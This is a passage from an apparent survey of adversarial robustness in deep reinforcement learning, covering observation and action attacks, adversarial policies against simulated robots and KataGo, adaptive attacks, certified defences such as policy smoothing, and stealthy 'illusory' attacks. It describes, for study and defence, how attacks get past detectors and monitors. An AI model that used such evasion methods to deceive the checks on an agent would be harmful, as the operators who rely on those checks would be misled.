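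Their earlier comparison had no undefended agent, but its figures for three other defences are identical to those of Liang and colleagues, whose undefended PPO agent is therefore a reasonable baseline. Compared with that agent, a set of five policies lost 0.3% of natural return on HalfCheetah (7,095 compared with 7,117) and gained 1% on Ant, 15% on Hopper and 41% on Walker2d. The set's lowest return under attack was 4,411 on HalfCheetah and 4,312 on Ant, both higher than WocaR's. These results suggest that most of the natural return that single-policy defences lose on these tasks is avoidable.

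Adaptation takes time, though. If each of an episode's H steps earns between 0 and 1, the agent's average return over T episodes falls short of the best of its K policies by at most

2H × √(K × ln K ÷ T)

With five policies and 800 episodes, the guarantee allows a shortfall of 20% of the maximum return. Reducing it to 1% would take about 320,000 episodes. In the MuJoCo tests, the agent did much better than the guarantee and found the best policy within 800 episodes. Even 800 trips would be unacceptable for a real car if the wrong policy could cause a fatal crash on the first trip. The agent also has to observe its own returns during use, which requires a trustworthy measure of reward.

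The set of policies can also become too large. Liu and colleagues prove that some tasks with only two states and two actions need at least 2^H policies, where H is the number of steps, to bring the shortfall below 1/4. A 20-step task of this kind needs more than a million. In their robot tests, however, three or fewer policies were enough to beat the other defences.

### Limiting the attacker during training

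Another way to preserve natural return is to train against weaker attacks. Schott and colleagues limit each attack so that a share α of the return at stake remains achievable. An attack is permitted only if the best policy adapted to it can earn at least

R_worst + α × (R_natural − R_worst)

where R_natural is the best return without an attack and R_worst is the best return against the strongest attacker. The rule applies separately to every state and action, so it allows stronger attacks in an open field than on a narrow bridge.

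In the signal example, R_natural is 9 and R_worst is 4. With α = 0.6, the agent must still be able to earn 7, so the attacker may swap at most one signal in seven (9 − 14/7 = 7). The best response to that attacker is to obey the signal. This keeps the natural return of 9, but the car earns −5 if a real attacker swaps every signal. Here the method avoids losing performance only by preparing for a weaker attacker.

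For tasks too large to solve exactly, Schott and colleagues estimate these returns with neural networks and a slightly older copy of the agent. At each step, the program tries 40 attack strengths and finds the strongest one predicted to leave the agent with enough return. It then picks a strength at random, usually below that limit but occasionally above it.

In tests on HalfCheetah, an agent already trained for 20 million steps was trained with the method for 30 million more. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, with 0.6 the best. Agents trained against attacks of one fixed strength did well mainly at that strength. Agents trained against random strengths did well across a wider range, but the agent with α = 0.6 got more reward both with and without an attack. The evidence is limited to one task, three training runs per setting and attacks that follow simple formulas, which are often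 weaker than learned attacks.

Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, also adjust the attacker's strength during training, but their attacker interferes with actions. If the agent chooses action a and the attacker chooses ā, the action carried out is

(1 − ε) × a + ε × ā

In preliminary tests for A2P, a fixed ε of 0.2 clearly reduced attack-free performance on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while 0.01 preserved it but generally gave less protection when the robot's mass changed. A2P starts with ε at 0.1 and adjusts it according to the distance between the actions a and ā. The formula raises ε when the two actions are closer than they have recently been, although the accompanying text describes weakening the attack in that case. Raising ε would make sense as a way to keep the disturbance steady, because the size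 of the disturbance is ε times the distance.

A2P's returns during training came close to those of ordinary SAC on most of four robot tasks, while training with a fixed ε did worse. A2P also avoids the need to train many agents to find a good fixed ε. The A2P agents coped better with changes to the robot's mass and the ground's friction, tested in 121 combinations per task. These tests mostly involved changed physics, so they provide little evidence about deliberate attacks. In the one reported test with altered observations, on Hopper, the best A2P agent's return fell by 14%, from 3,043 to 2,621, but the results include no undefended agent for comparison.

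### Telling an inherent conflict from a weak algorithm

In a small task, a designer can calculate the best possible trade-off and compare it with the trained agent's results. The half-trained car earns 2 without an attack, which is 7 points below the best natural return. A car that always goes earns 4 with or without the attack, so better training could recover 2 of those 7 points without weakening protection. The car must give up the other 5 to be immune to swapped signals.

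This calculation is infeasible for large tasks, but a designer can look for pairs of states that cause an inherent conflict because they need different actions and the attacker can make them look the same. The designer can record states that a well-trained agent visits, find pairs less than 2ε apart, and estimate how much return the agent would lose by taking the same action in both. If such pairs are rare and the loss is small, a large drop in natural return probably comes from the training method. The check can miss rare states, and it depends on accurate Q-values.

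Another test is to reduce the budget ε. An inherent loss should disappear once ε is too small to make states that need different actions look the same, as it does for the signal light at ε = 0.3. If natural return stays low at that budget, the training method is the cause. Starting adversarial training from a good ordinary policy can also help to identify the cause. If the resulting agent has a higher natural return than one trained from scratch and is at least as robust, the training from scratch probably got stuck at a suboptimal policy.

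If one agent has both a higher natural return and a higher worst-case return than another, the other agent's loss of performance was at least partly avoidable. Failing to find a better agent is much weaker evidence that the loss was unavoidable, because a future algorithm might produce one. An agent may also seem better on both measures only because the attacks used to test it were too weak.

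## Why do defended agents fall to attacks they were not built for?

A defended agent can fall to a new attack for two reasons. The attack may lie outside the threat model the defence was built for, or the attacker may stay within that threat model but design the attack to get past the defence, which is called an adaptive attack.

Suppose a threat model lets an attacker shift a car's reading of its distance from the centre line by up to 2 metres. The car's detector rejects any reading that differs from the last one by more than 0.5 metres. The designer tests it with an attack that shifts the reading by 2 metres at once, and the detector always catches it. An attacker who knows the rule adds 0.1 metres per observation instead. At ten observations a second, the reading is wrong by the full 2 metres after two seconds, and the detector never reacts. This attacker has adapted to the detector while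 staying within the threat model. Another attacker goes outside the threat model by parking a lorry across the lane and leaving the sensor alone. A better test with altered readings would have exposed the first weakness but not the second.

### Opponents that win without playing well

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied attackers who cannot alter an agent's observations and can only move their bodies in a shared environment. The targeted agents were simulated robots that had learned competitive games by self-play, practising against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. The team froze each agent and used PPO to train an attacker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. The attacker could see the agent's actions but not its network.

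In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games. An attacker trained to play the blocker won 86% while lying on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact. A motionless opponent and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the falls.

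To find the cause, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the runner by fixing it at a typical starting value in the runner's observations.

| Runner | Loses to ordinary blocker | Loses to attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sees the opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see the opponent | 78% | 1% |

The attacker had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw. Hiding the opponent stops this, but it also removes useful information, as ignoring the roadside signal does. The sighted runner loses 47% of games without the attacker and 86% of games with it, while the blinded runner loses 78% and 1% respectively. Blinding the runner therefore reduces its overall losses only if the attacker appears in more than about 27% of games.

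The attack was less successful in other games. In a sumo match between humanoids, a player loses by falling, so the attacker could not lie down. It knelt in the centre of the ring, and one victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against two other victims, it won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. It was weaker still in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that agents are more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of what they observe. The attacker controlled 24 of the numbers observed by a humanoid victim, but only 15 of those observed by a four-legged one. A four-legged robot is also harder to topple, which could also explain the weaker result.

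The team then tried to defend the runner by fine-tuning it, or training it further. One version trained only against the attacker. The other faced either the attacker or an ordinary blocker, picked at random before each game. The attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10% against both versions. (The undefended runner's loss rate was one percentage point higher in these tests than in the masking tests.) The first version lost the ability to play against the ordinary blocker. The second kept more of that ability, but the ordinary blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%.

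Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the two fine-tuned runners. These attackers won at least as often as the original attacker had before the defence. The second runner had lost its protection but still did nine percentage points worse against ordinary opponents.

The new attackers won in a different way, by tripping the runner while lying on the ground. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have protected the runner against attacks that only confuse it. Gleave and colleagues suggest that training against a growing pool of opponents might remove more weaknesses.

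### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go should be a favourable setting for robustness. Both players see the whole board, so an attacker cannot make two different positions look the same. The conflict in the signal example therefore does not arise. The attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a search that looks ahead from the current position. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The team could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

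The first attacker made KataGo pass too early when it played without search, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. This patch had little effect on ordinary play. Against the unpatched program, the patched one won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with search.

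A new attacker trained against the patched program found a much more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones, a strategy known as the cyclic attack. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched program when the program played without search, and 95.7% when it used 4,096 visits, a level at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched program, the attacker won 72% of games even at 10 million visits.

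The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professional Go players, yet amateurs beat the attacker. An agent's results against ordinary opponents can therefore be very weak evidence of its worst-case performance. The same strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already built the first defence by starting a small share of practice games from cyclic positions, 0.08% in December 2022 and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker.

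For the second defence, the team trained the program and the attacker in turn, as ATLA does, for nine rounds. The program played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill in ordinary games.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo uses. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore misjudge large rings, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

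They then trained new attackers against all three defences:

| Defence | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 version | Not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
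| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks were variants of the one the defences were meant to stop. Human players see little difference between the variants and find them about equally easy to counter. The programs seem to have learned to handle the particular shapes that appeared in training without learning the general idea of a ring.

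The transformer's failure shows that convolutional networks are not the only cause. The original attacker, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that practises only against itself meets opponents with its own blind spots. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. Their transformer was slower to train than a convolutional program and weaker with the same amount of search.

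More search made the defended programs harder to beat, but it requires more computation for every move. The defences also increased the computation needed to find attacks. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against known ones.

But finding an attack still took much less computing than training the whole program. The attacker from the ninth round used 26% as much computing as the program it faced, and the separately trained attacker used less than 5%. Because the total was very large, the separately trained attacker needed about 500 days on one data-centre chip, or five days on 100 chips, to win more than 60% of games at 256 visits. Tseng and colleagues think that training on enough different attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, but that this would require ways to find attacks with less computing.

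### Attacks outside the threat model

Many defences against altered observations assume that the attacker can change each value in an observation only slightly. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* argues that such changes rarely alter what an image shows. In a driving simulator, shifting each pixel by up to 15 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255 produced visible noise but left the pedestrians where they were.

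*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* presents SHIFT, an attack that replaces whole frames with ones generated by a diffusion model. The model learns from normal play which frames could plausibly come next, and the attacker steers it towards realistic frames that lead the agent to a bad action. One version, SHIFT-O, follows the true course of events but may leave out something important, such as a pedestrian. Another version, SHIFT-I, continues from the false frames the agent has already seen, so a driving agent may act as if it has passed a crossing it has not yet reached.

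Erasing a pedestrian changes a few pixels by far more than a small budget allows and leaves the rest of the image almost untouched. On a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, SHIFT-O frames from the Atari game Freeway scored 0.999, while frames altered by PGD with a budget of 15 brightness levels scored 0.746. A limit on the change per pixel would therefore exclude SHIFT-O but allow PGD, even though PGD alters the image more conspicuously.

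The next table gives average returns when SHIFT alters every frame in Freeway and in the driving simulator AirSim. The first three defended agents were trained to resist small changes, while DP-DQN and DMBP use diffusion models to reconstruct the true observation.

| Agent | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended, no attack | 34.1 | 34.1 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
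| Undefended | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

In Freeway, all five defences helped against SHIFT-O. In AirSim, the three agents trained to resist small changes earned less than the undefended agent under both versions of the attack. The comparison omits their natural returns, so they may have driven worse even without an attack. Tests within the small-change threat model can also be misleading. In Freeway, DP-DQN still earned 29.0 under the PGD attack but only 10.6 under SHIFT-I.

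SHIFT requires a powerful attacker who knows the true state at every moment, has a copy of the agent's policy and can replace whole camera frames. Replacing whole frames goes beyond the small-change threat model, and the attacker also adapts to the agent by using the agent's own Q-function to choose the false frames.

An attacker can harm an agent without altering its observations or playing against it. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained neutral agents to disrupt battles in the computer game StarCraft II and traffic in a driving simulator. These agents took no part in the victims' task and influenced the victims only through the shared environment. They did not know the victims' rewards, so they learned from estimates of how much they had damaged or delayed the victims. The victims' win rates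 fell by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft maps, by 80% on a simulated highway and by 40% at an intersection.

Some of this harm may be unavoidable. If another vehicle blocks the road, even the best driver may arrive late. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games partly because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a cooperative task such as driving. Without the best possible response for comparison, the neutral-agent results do not show whether the victims have a weakness or face a harder task.

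Peng and colleagues retrained the victims on one StarCraft map against three neutral attackers. The victims' win rate rose from 0% to 80% under attack but fell from 95% to 35% without an attack. At those rates, retraining raises the overall win rate only if the attackers appear in more than 43% of games. The retraining had not converged, and Gleave and colleagues' runner lost far less of its normal skill when it practised against both attackers and ordinary opponents.

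Two existing defences also had trouble. CAMP, which protects against altered observations, left the victim with a win rate of 6% under attack, compared with 100% without an attack. It was not designed to handle misleading behaviour by other agents. PATROL, which trains against hostile opponents in two-player games, had win rates of 82% under attack and 98% without. When Peng and colleagues changed the number of attackers and retrained them, the win rate under attack fell to 38%. They made both changes together, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the retraining.

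Training against one kind of change may make an agent more vulnerable to another. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared ordinary Atari agents with adversarially trained ones, which are trained to resist small worst-case changes. The tests used changes that require no knowledge of the agent, such as blurring, small rotations and different brightness. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel almost completely destroyed the performance of the adversarially trained agents but barely affected the ordinary ones.

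Korkmaz suggests that training against adversarial changes, which mainly add fine detail to an image, leaves agents more exposed to broad changes, such as changes in brightness. An analysis of the images confirms that the two kinds of change differ in this way, but it does not show that the difference makes the agents fragile.

Korkmaz's claim that ordinary training produces more robust policies is also too broad. In a separate comparison on BankHeist and Pong, most of the changes reduced all the agents to nearly the lowest possible score. The clearest exception was blurring the images in BankHeist, which caused 98% of the largest possible loss for the ordinary agent but only 0.3% for one trained adversarially with SA-DQN's penalty. A third agent, trained with Radial, lost about as much as the ordinary one. Training against small worst-case changes can evidently help with some natural changes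 and hurt with others.

### A defence that held up better

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) reports more encouraging results. The defence leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds two networks with memory. An autoencoder detects tampering from its reconstruction error, and a denoiser estimates the true observation. The agent uses that estimate only when the autoencoder detects tampering.

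The team tested the defence on five simulated robots, each with one policy trained by PPO and one by TD3, another algorithm for continuous actions. With no attack, the defended agents kept 91% to 100% of their natural return.

The denoiser was trained on observations altered by two kinds of attack, but it also helped against two others. For example, against a learned attacker not used in that training, the TD3 agent on Hopper earned 2,814 with the denoiser and 267 without it. A defence can therefore protect against some attacks it was not trained on, at least within the same budget.

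Xiong and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks. For three of the four kinds, they attacked the denoiser and policy together, looking for changes that would harm the agent without setting off the detector. For the fourth, they trained the learned attacker with the defence in place. In the worst case, the agent's return fell by 28%, far less than the collapses in Go and the robot games.

The 28% is only the additional loss from adapting the attack. It comes from the TD3 agent on Ant, which earned 5,804 with the defence and no attack. A plain attack lowered its return to 3,516, and the adaptive version lowered it to about 2,530, a total loss of about 56%. The defence was still valuable, because the undefended agent earned only 603 under the plain attack. The PPO agent on Ant did worse, falling from 5,538 to 1,042 under a plain attack, a loss of 81%.

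Adaptive attacks stronger than those tested probably exist. In 23 of the 40 tests, the defended agent earned up to 63% more under the adaptive attack than under the plain one. An attacker who knows about a defence can still use the plain attack, so the best adaptive attack must be at least as strong. The search evidently failed to find it in those 23 tests.

Xiong and colleagues point out that the attacker has to fool the detector and policy together, and that both added networks use random sampling. These features make the search harder, but an attacker can average over many random samples to see more clearly which changes work. The test therefore shows only that four particular adaptive attacks did limited extra damage, and another adaptive attack might achieve more than 28%.

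### What a finite set of tests can establish

Testers can try only some of the permitted attacks, so the lowest return they force is an upper limit on the worst-case return. An agent that withstands a thousand attacks may still fall to one that nobody tried.

Testing an agent against randomly chosen attacks can miss the few that make it fail. Mohan and colleagues' highway agent observes 25 numbers, so an attacker who shifts each number up or down by the full budget has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, choices at a single step. If 34 of those choices cause a crash, a tester who tries 1,000 at random has a 99.9% chance of missing them all. The tester could correctly conclude that random changes rarely cause a crash, but an attacker who uses the policy's weaknesses to guide the search may quickly find one of the 34.

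An attack's failure may also be due more to the attacker's training than to the defence. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the new attackers in rounds five, six and eight of the Go experiment did relatively poorly because they had got stuck during training. Their results could have looked like progress in the defence, but the attacker from the ninth round later beat all the earlier versions of the program, even when those versions used a lot of search.

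In the same experiment, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 visits, and training the attacker further no longer helped it. A tester who had used only that attacker might have judged the program almost safe with that much search. The ninth-round attacker still won 42% of games when the program used 16 times as many visits.

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a defence works when the evaluation is adaptive. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence, trains new attackers from several starting points, and continues until more computing no longer improves the attacks. The starting point can matter a great deal. Tseng and colleagues found the non-cyclic attack on KataGo by starting from an early version of the cyclic attacker, before it had learned its cyclic strategy.

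Testers should keep the plain attacks in the test, so that a failed adaptive attack cannot make the defence look better. They can also raise the perturbation budget until the observations contain no useful information. If an agent that needs its observations still performs well, something is wrong with the attack.

A claim about every attack within a budget still needs a proof, and even that would not cover a parked lorry.

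A thorough test can, however, support a claim about how much effort an attack takes. Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by the computing power needed to train a successful attacker. This measure is most relevant when attackers have limited resources and must find a weakness themselves. Once someone has found an attack, others may be able to copy it with very little effort, as human players did with the cyclic attack on KataGo.

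## What can a mathematical guarantee of robustness promise?

The defended Go programs had no certificate (a proven lower limit on performance), so each new attacker could expose another weakness. Some certificates cover a single action and others the return of a whole episode.

### One action or a whole episode

A one-step certificate gives a distance by which an attacker can shift an observation without changing the agent's action. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, calculate this distance for agents that use Q-functions. Their method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the observation many times and averages the resulting Q-values. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible value and 1 the highest. The action cannot change if the total shift is at most

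r = (σ ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(Q₁) − Φ⁻¹(Q₂)]

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share back into z. With σ = 0.1 and averages of 0.8 and 0.5, r is about 0.042. Doubling the noise would double r if the averages stayed the same, but averaging over a wider range of readings tends to bring the two averages closer together. If they became 0.7 and 0.6 at σ = 0.2, r would fall to about 0.027.

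If the one-step certificate holds at every step, the agent acts as it would without an attack and loses no return. If it fails at even one of 200 steps, the attacker may be able to steer the car onto a part of the track that no certificate covers. One version of CROP handles this by searching through the actions an attacker could cause, but the number of cases grows quickly. Two possible actions at each of 20 uncertain steps give about a million sequences.

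A certificate for the whole episode can allow some actions to change as long as the return stays high enough. In Pong, for example, a wrong move hardly matters while the ball is moving away from the paddle.

The proof is harder for an episode than for a single image because an attacker can react to what the agent has already done. For a single image, the standard proof compares two bell curves of the same shape, one centred on the true image and one on the altered image. In an episode, the agent's actions reveal something about the noise it has just added. If a car suddenly steers left, an attacker can infer that the noise shifted its position reading to the right and choose the next change accordingly. The altered observations then no longer follow a shifted bell curve, so the standard proof fails.

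### Policy smoothing

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee that holds even against this kind of attacker. The agent adds fresh random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every number in each observation before choosing an action. The attacker may change any observation, but the square root of the sum of all the squared changes in the episode must not exceed B. If the noisy agent reaches a target score with probability p when nobody attacks, then

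probability of reaching the target under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Suppose p is 0.95 and σ is 0.2, so Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.645. With a budget of B = 0.2, B/σ is 1 and the guarantee is Φ(1.645 − 1), or about 0.74. With B = 0.4, it falls to about 0.36.

A game with one step shows where the formula comes from. The true reading is 0, and the agent wins if its noisy reading is below 0.329, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the true value, so it wins 95% of the time. An attacker who adds 0.2 to the reading reduces the margin to 0.129, or 0.645 standard deviations, and the agent then wins 74% of the time. The formula guarantees exactly 74%, so nobody can improve it without assuming something about the task. Kumar and colleagues prove that no attacker in any longer game can push the probability below this limit, however the attacker spreads the changes over time.

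With more noise, the guarantee declines more slowly as B grows, but the agent's observations become less accurate, which usually lowers p. The table uses invented values of p to show the trade-off.

| Noise (σ) | No attack (p) | Guarantee at B = 0.2 | Guarantee at B = 0.4 | Guarantee at B = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
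| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers performance by ten percentage points when nobody attacks, but raises the guarantee at B = 0.4 from 36% to 51%. A designer who expects attacks no larger than 0.2 would get both lower performance without an attack and a weaker guarantee. Training the agent with the same noise, as Kumar and colleagues do, helps it cope with the noise but cannot restore information that the noise has hidden.

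The budget covers the whole episode, so the change it allows in each frame can be very small. In their Atari tests, Huang and colleagues often halved an agent's performance by changing each pixel by 0.001. Making that change to every pixel in 100 frames of 84 by 84 pixels uses a budget of 0.84. With p = 0.95 and σ = 0.2, the guarantee against it is only about 0.5%.

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), a task where a car must climb a hill, and shortened versions of Pong and Freeway. On CartPole and one-round Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed return was higher than an undefended agent's return under an actual attack. When they attacked the smoothed agents, the return stayed well above the guarantee. They could not tell whether the guarantee was too low or the attack too weak.

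Nobody knows p exactly, so the team estimated each guarantee with 95% confidence from 10,000 episodes. At the lowest noise level on CartPole, running these episodes one after another would take about 33 minutes, twice as long as training the agent. Once the agent is in use, adding the noise takes almost no extra computation.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has scored 21 goals. Suppose an attacker makes a change of size 0.2 in each of 25 rounds, for a total size of 0.2 × √25 = 1. If the agent normally reaches a target score 95% of the time, the method with σ = 0.2 guarantees only a 0.04% chance of reaching it under this attack. If each round were a separate game that the agent normally won 95% of the time, the guarantee would be 74% per round. The guarantee for the full game is so low because it must also hold for tasks in which one early mistake ruins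 everything that follows, whereas a lost round in Pong has little effect on the next.

Kumar and colleagues guarantee an average score by applying the formula to many target scores and combining the results. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) instead solves a single optimisation problem to find the lowest average return among all distributions of episodes close enough to the one measured under noise. Its guarantees were higher at larger budgets, especially on Freeway, but the advantage shrank as the noise increased.

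If the score in the one-step game falls steadily as the reading rises, an attacker can lower the average to exactly the level the original formula gives. No valid method that uses only the scores measured under noise can then guarantee a higher average, so the improvement presumably comes from how the two methods handle a finite sample of episodes.

Mu and colleagues also certify agents against an attacker who replaces some of their actions. To get this guarantee on CartPole, the agent must deliberately take the worse of its two actions with a fixed probability at every step. At a probability of 10%, it would do so about 20 times in 200 steps, even when nobody attacks.

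CROP also offers guarantees for the return. The CROP paper reports tests of nine training methods on four tasks, in which attacks often lowered the return almost to the guaranteed minimum. Mu and colleagues found that CROP's guarantee for the average return was much weaker than policy smoothing's. They add that CROP does not cover an attacker who adapts to the agent's earlier behaviour.

### Choosing the action with the best worst case

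CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning) makes a trained Q-network's choice of actions more cautious instead of adding noise. The method, described in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020), considers every possible true state within ε of the observed one. For each action, it uses bound propagation to find a lower bound on the Q-value across those states, and the agent takes the action with the highest lower bound.

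Suppose a car's sensor reading shows an obstacle just outside its path. Driving on is worth 10 if the reading is right, but could be worth −20 if the obstacle is slightly closer. Waiting is worth 3 in either case. An ordinary agent drives on, while CARRL waits and gives up 7 points whenever the reading is right. A larger ε and looser bounds both make this caution more common.

An earlier paper, *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), tested CARRL on CartPole, where the highest possible return is 200. An ordinary agent earned 199 without noise and 141 when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 was added to all its observations. CARRL, with ε set to 0.05, earned 180 under the same noise. This result is encouraging, but the certificate does not explain it, because most of the noise was larger than 0.05 and the true state therefore usually lay outside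 the set CARRL considered.

Kumar and colleagues also point out that the original method certifies the network's estimate of return rather than the return itself. If the network wrongly values driving into an obstacle at 10, calculating the lower limit correctly will not reveal the mistake.

### Guarantees that count risk

An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend the ReCePS method to a measure that penalises variable returns:

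utility = (1/β) × log(average of e^(β × return))

The designer chooses a negative β, and a more negative value makes the agent more averse to risk. When β is close to zero, the utility is roughly the average return plus β/2 times the variance of the return. Suppose one policy always earns 5, while another earns 10 or 1 with equal probability. The second has the higher average, 5.5, but with β = −0.5 its utility is about 2.4, compared with 5 for the first.

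The method runs the agent with noisy observations, converts each episode's return into this measure and then solves an optimisation problem like the one in ReCePS. It uses a second, larger set of episodes to set a margin for sampling error, with 99% confidence. The team tested it on LunarLander, CartPole and a maintenance problem in which an operator can repair a machine at a cost of 2 or leave it until it fails at a cost of 5.

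On all three tasks, agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher guarantees than agents trained only on the average return, particularly at large budgets. This held even when the guarantee was for the average return. A possible reason, based on the repair task, is that a risk-averse agent repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly false reading of its wear is less likely to delay a necessary repair. But too much caution lowered the guarantees. On LunarLander, they rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. In the repair task, an over-cautious agent repairs machines that don't need it, for a penalty of 2 each time, whether or not anyone has tampered with the reading.

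The team ran no attacks against the agents, so it is hard to judge how tight these guarantees are. Some budgets are very large for the noise used. On LunarLander, the noise level σ was 0.05 and budgets ran up to 1. By the policy smoothing formula, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time without an attack has a guaranteed success rate of only 5% at a budget of 0.2, and almost zero at 0.5. Over much of the range of budgets tested, the calculated guarantee probably depends on a few of the worst episodes in the sample.

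The calculation also assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' theorem justifies this assumption for the two distance measures in the experiments, the sum of the changes and the square root of the sum of their squares. The paper's formulation also allows measures based on higher powers, which give little weight to many small changes compared with one large change. Under those measures, an attacker could do more damage by spreading the changes over the episode, so the calculated guarantee may be too high.

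### Where a certificate stops

Each certificate covers one type of attack, one distance measure and one budget. A guarantee for altered observations does not apply when an attacker changes the steering commands. It also does not cover attacks during training, because it takes the trained policy as given.

Even an attack on observations can exceed any useful perturbation budget. Erasing a pedestrian might change 200 pixels by half the full brightness range, which is a change of about 7 in Euclidean norm. That is 35 times the noise level when σ is 0.2, so the guarantee is effectively zero.

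The choice of distance measure also makes certificates hard to compare. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023) presents CAROL, a method that certifies the return of a whole episode. The paper describes the attack model used in the smoothing approach as weaker than its own because random noise smooths the perturbation. This is only partly fair, because the agent adds the noise itself and the attacker can adapt to the agent's behaviour. The smoothing model's limit on the total change over an episode seems a more important restriction.

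A certificate also assumes that the deployed agent is the one that was tested, working in the same environment. If p was 0.95 in a simulator but would be 0.8 on real roads, every guarantee calculated from it is too high. CARRL also assumes that nobody sabotaged its Q-network, because an attacker who controlled the training could make the network overvalue a harmful action. Policy smoothing's formula applies even to a sabotaged policy, provided that the change needed to trigger the sabotage is within B.

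### Attacks that look statistically normal

Designers cannot always rely on detecting attacks that are too large for a certificate. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2024) show in *Illusory Attacks* that an attacker can design false observations to evade detection. They use KL divergence to measure how much an attack changes the probabilities of different sequences of observations and actions. If the divergence is zero, no statistical test of those sequences can detect the attack, however much data it uses.

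The roadside signal shows how this works. The road is clear 90% of the time, so a car that keeps count would notice if an attacker swapped every signal. A stealthier attacker shows "clear" whenever the road is blocked. When the road is clear, the attacker shows "blocked" one time in nine, at random. "Clear" still appears exactly 90% of the time, so the signals alone reveal nothing. A car that obeys them goes on 80% of trips when the road is clear and on 10% of trips when it is blocked, and earns

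0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 3

instead of 9. Swapping every signal would reduce its return to −5, so the attacker gives up some damage in exchange for stealth.

The attack is difficult because the attacker must know how the environment normally behaves and how the agent responds, see the true state, and control what the agent observes. If the car could sense a crash after a "clear" signal, it would soon discover the deception unless the attacker falsified that observation too. A second sensor that the attacker cannot reach can therefore reveal a deception that a better statistical test could not.

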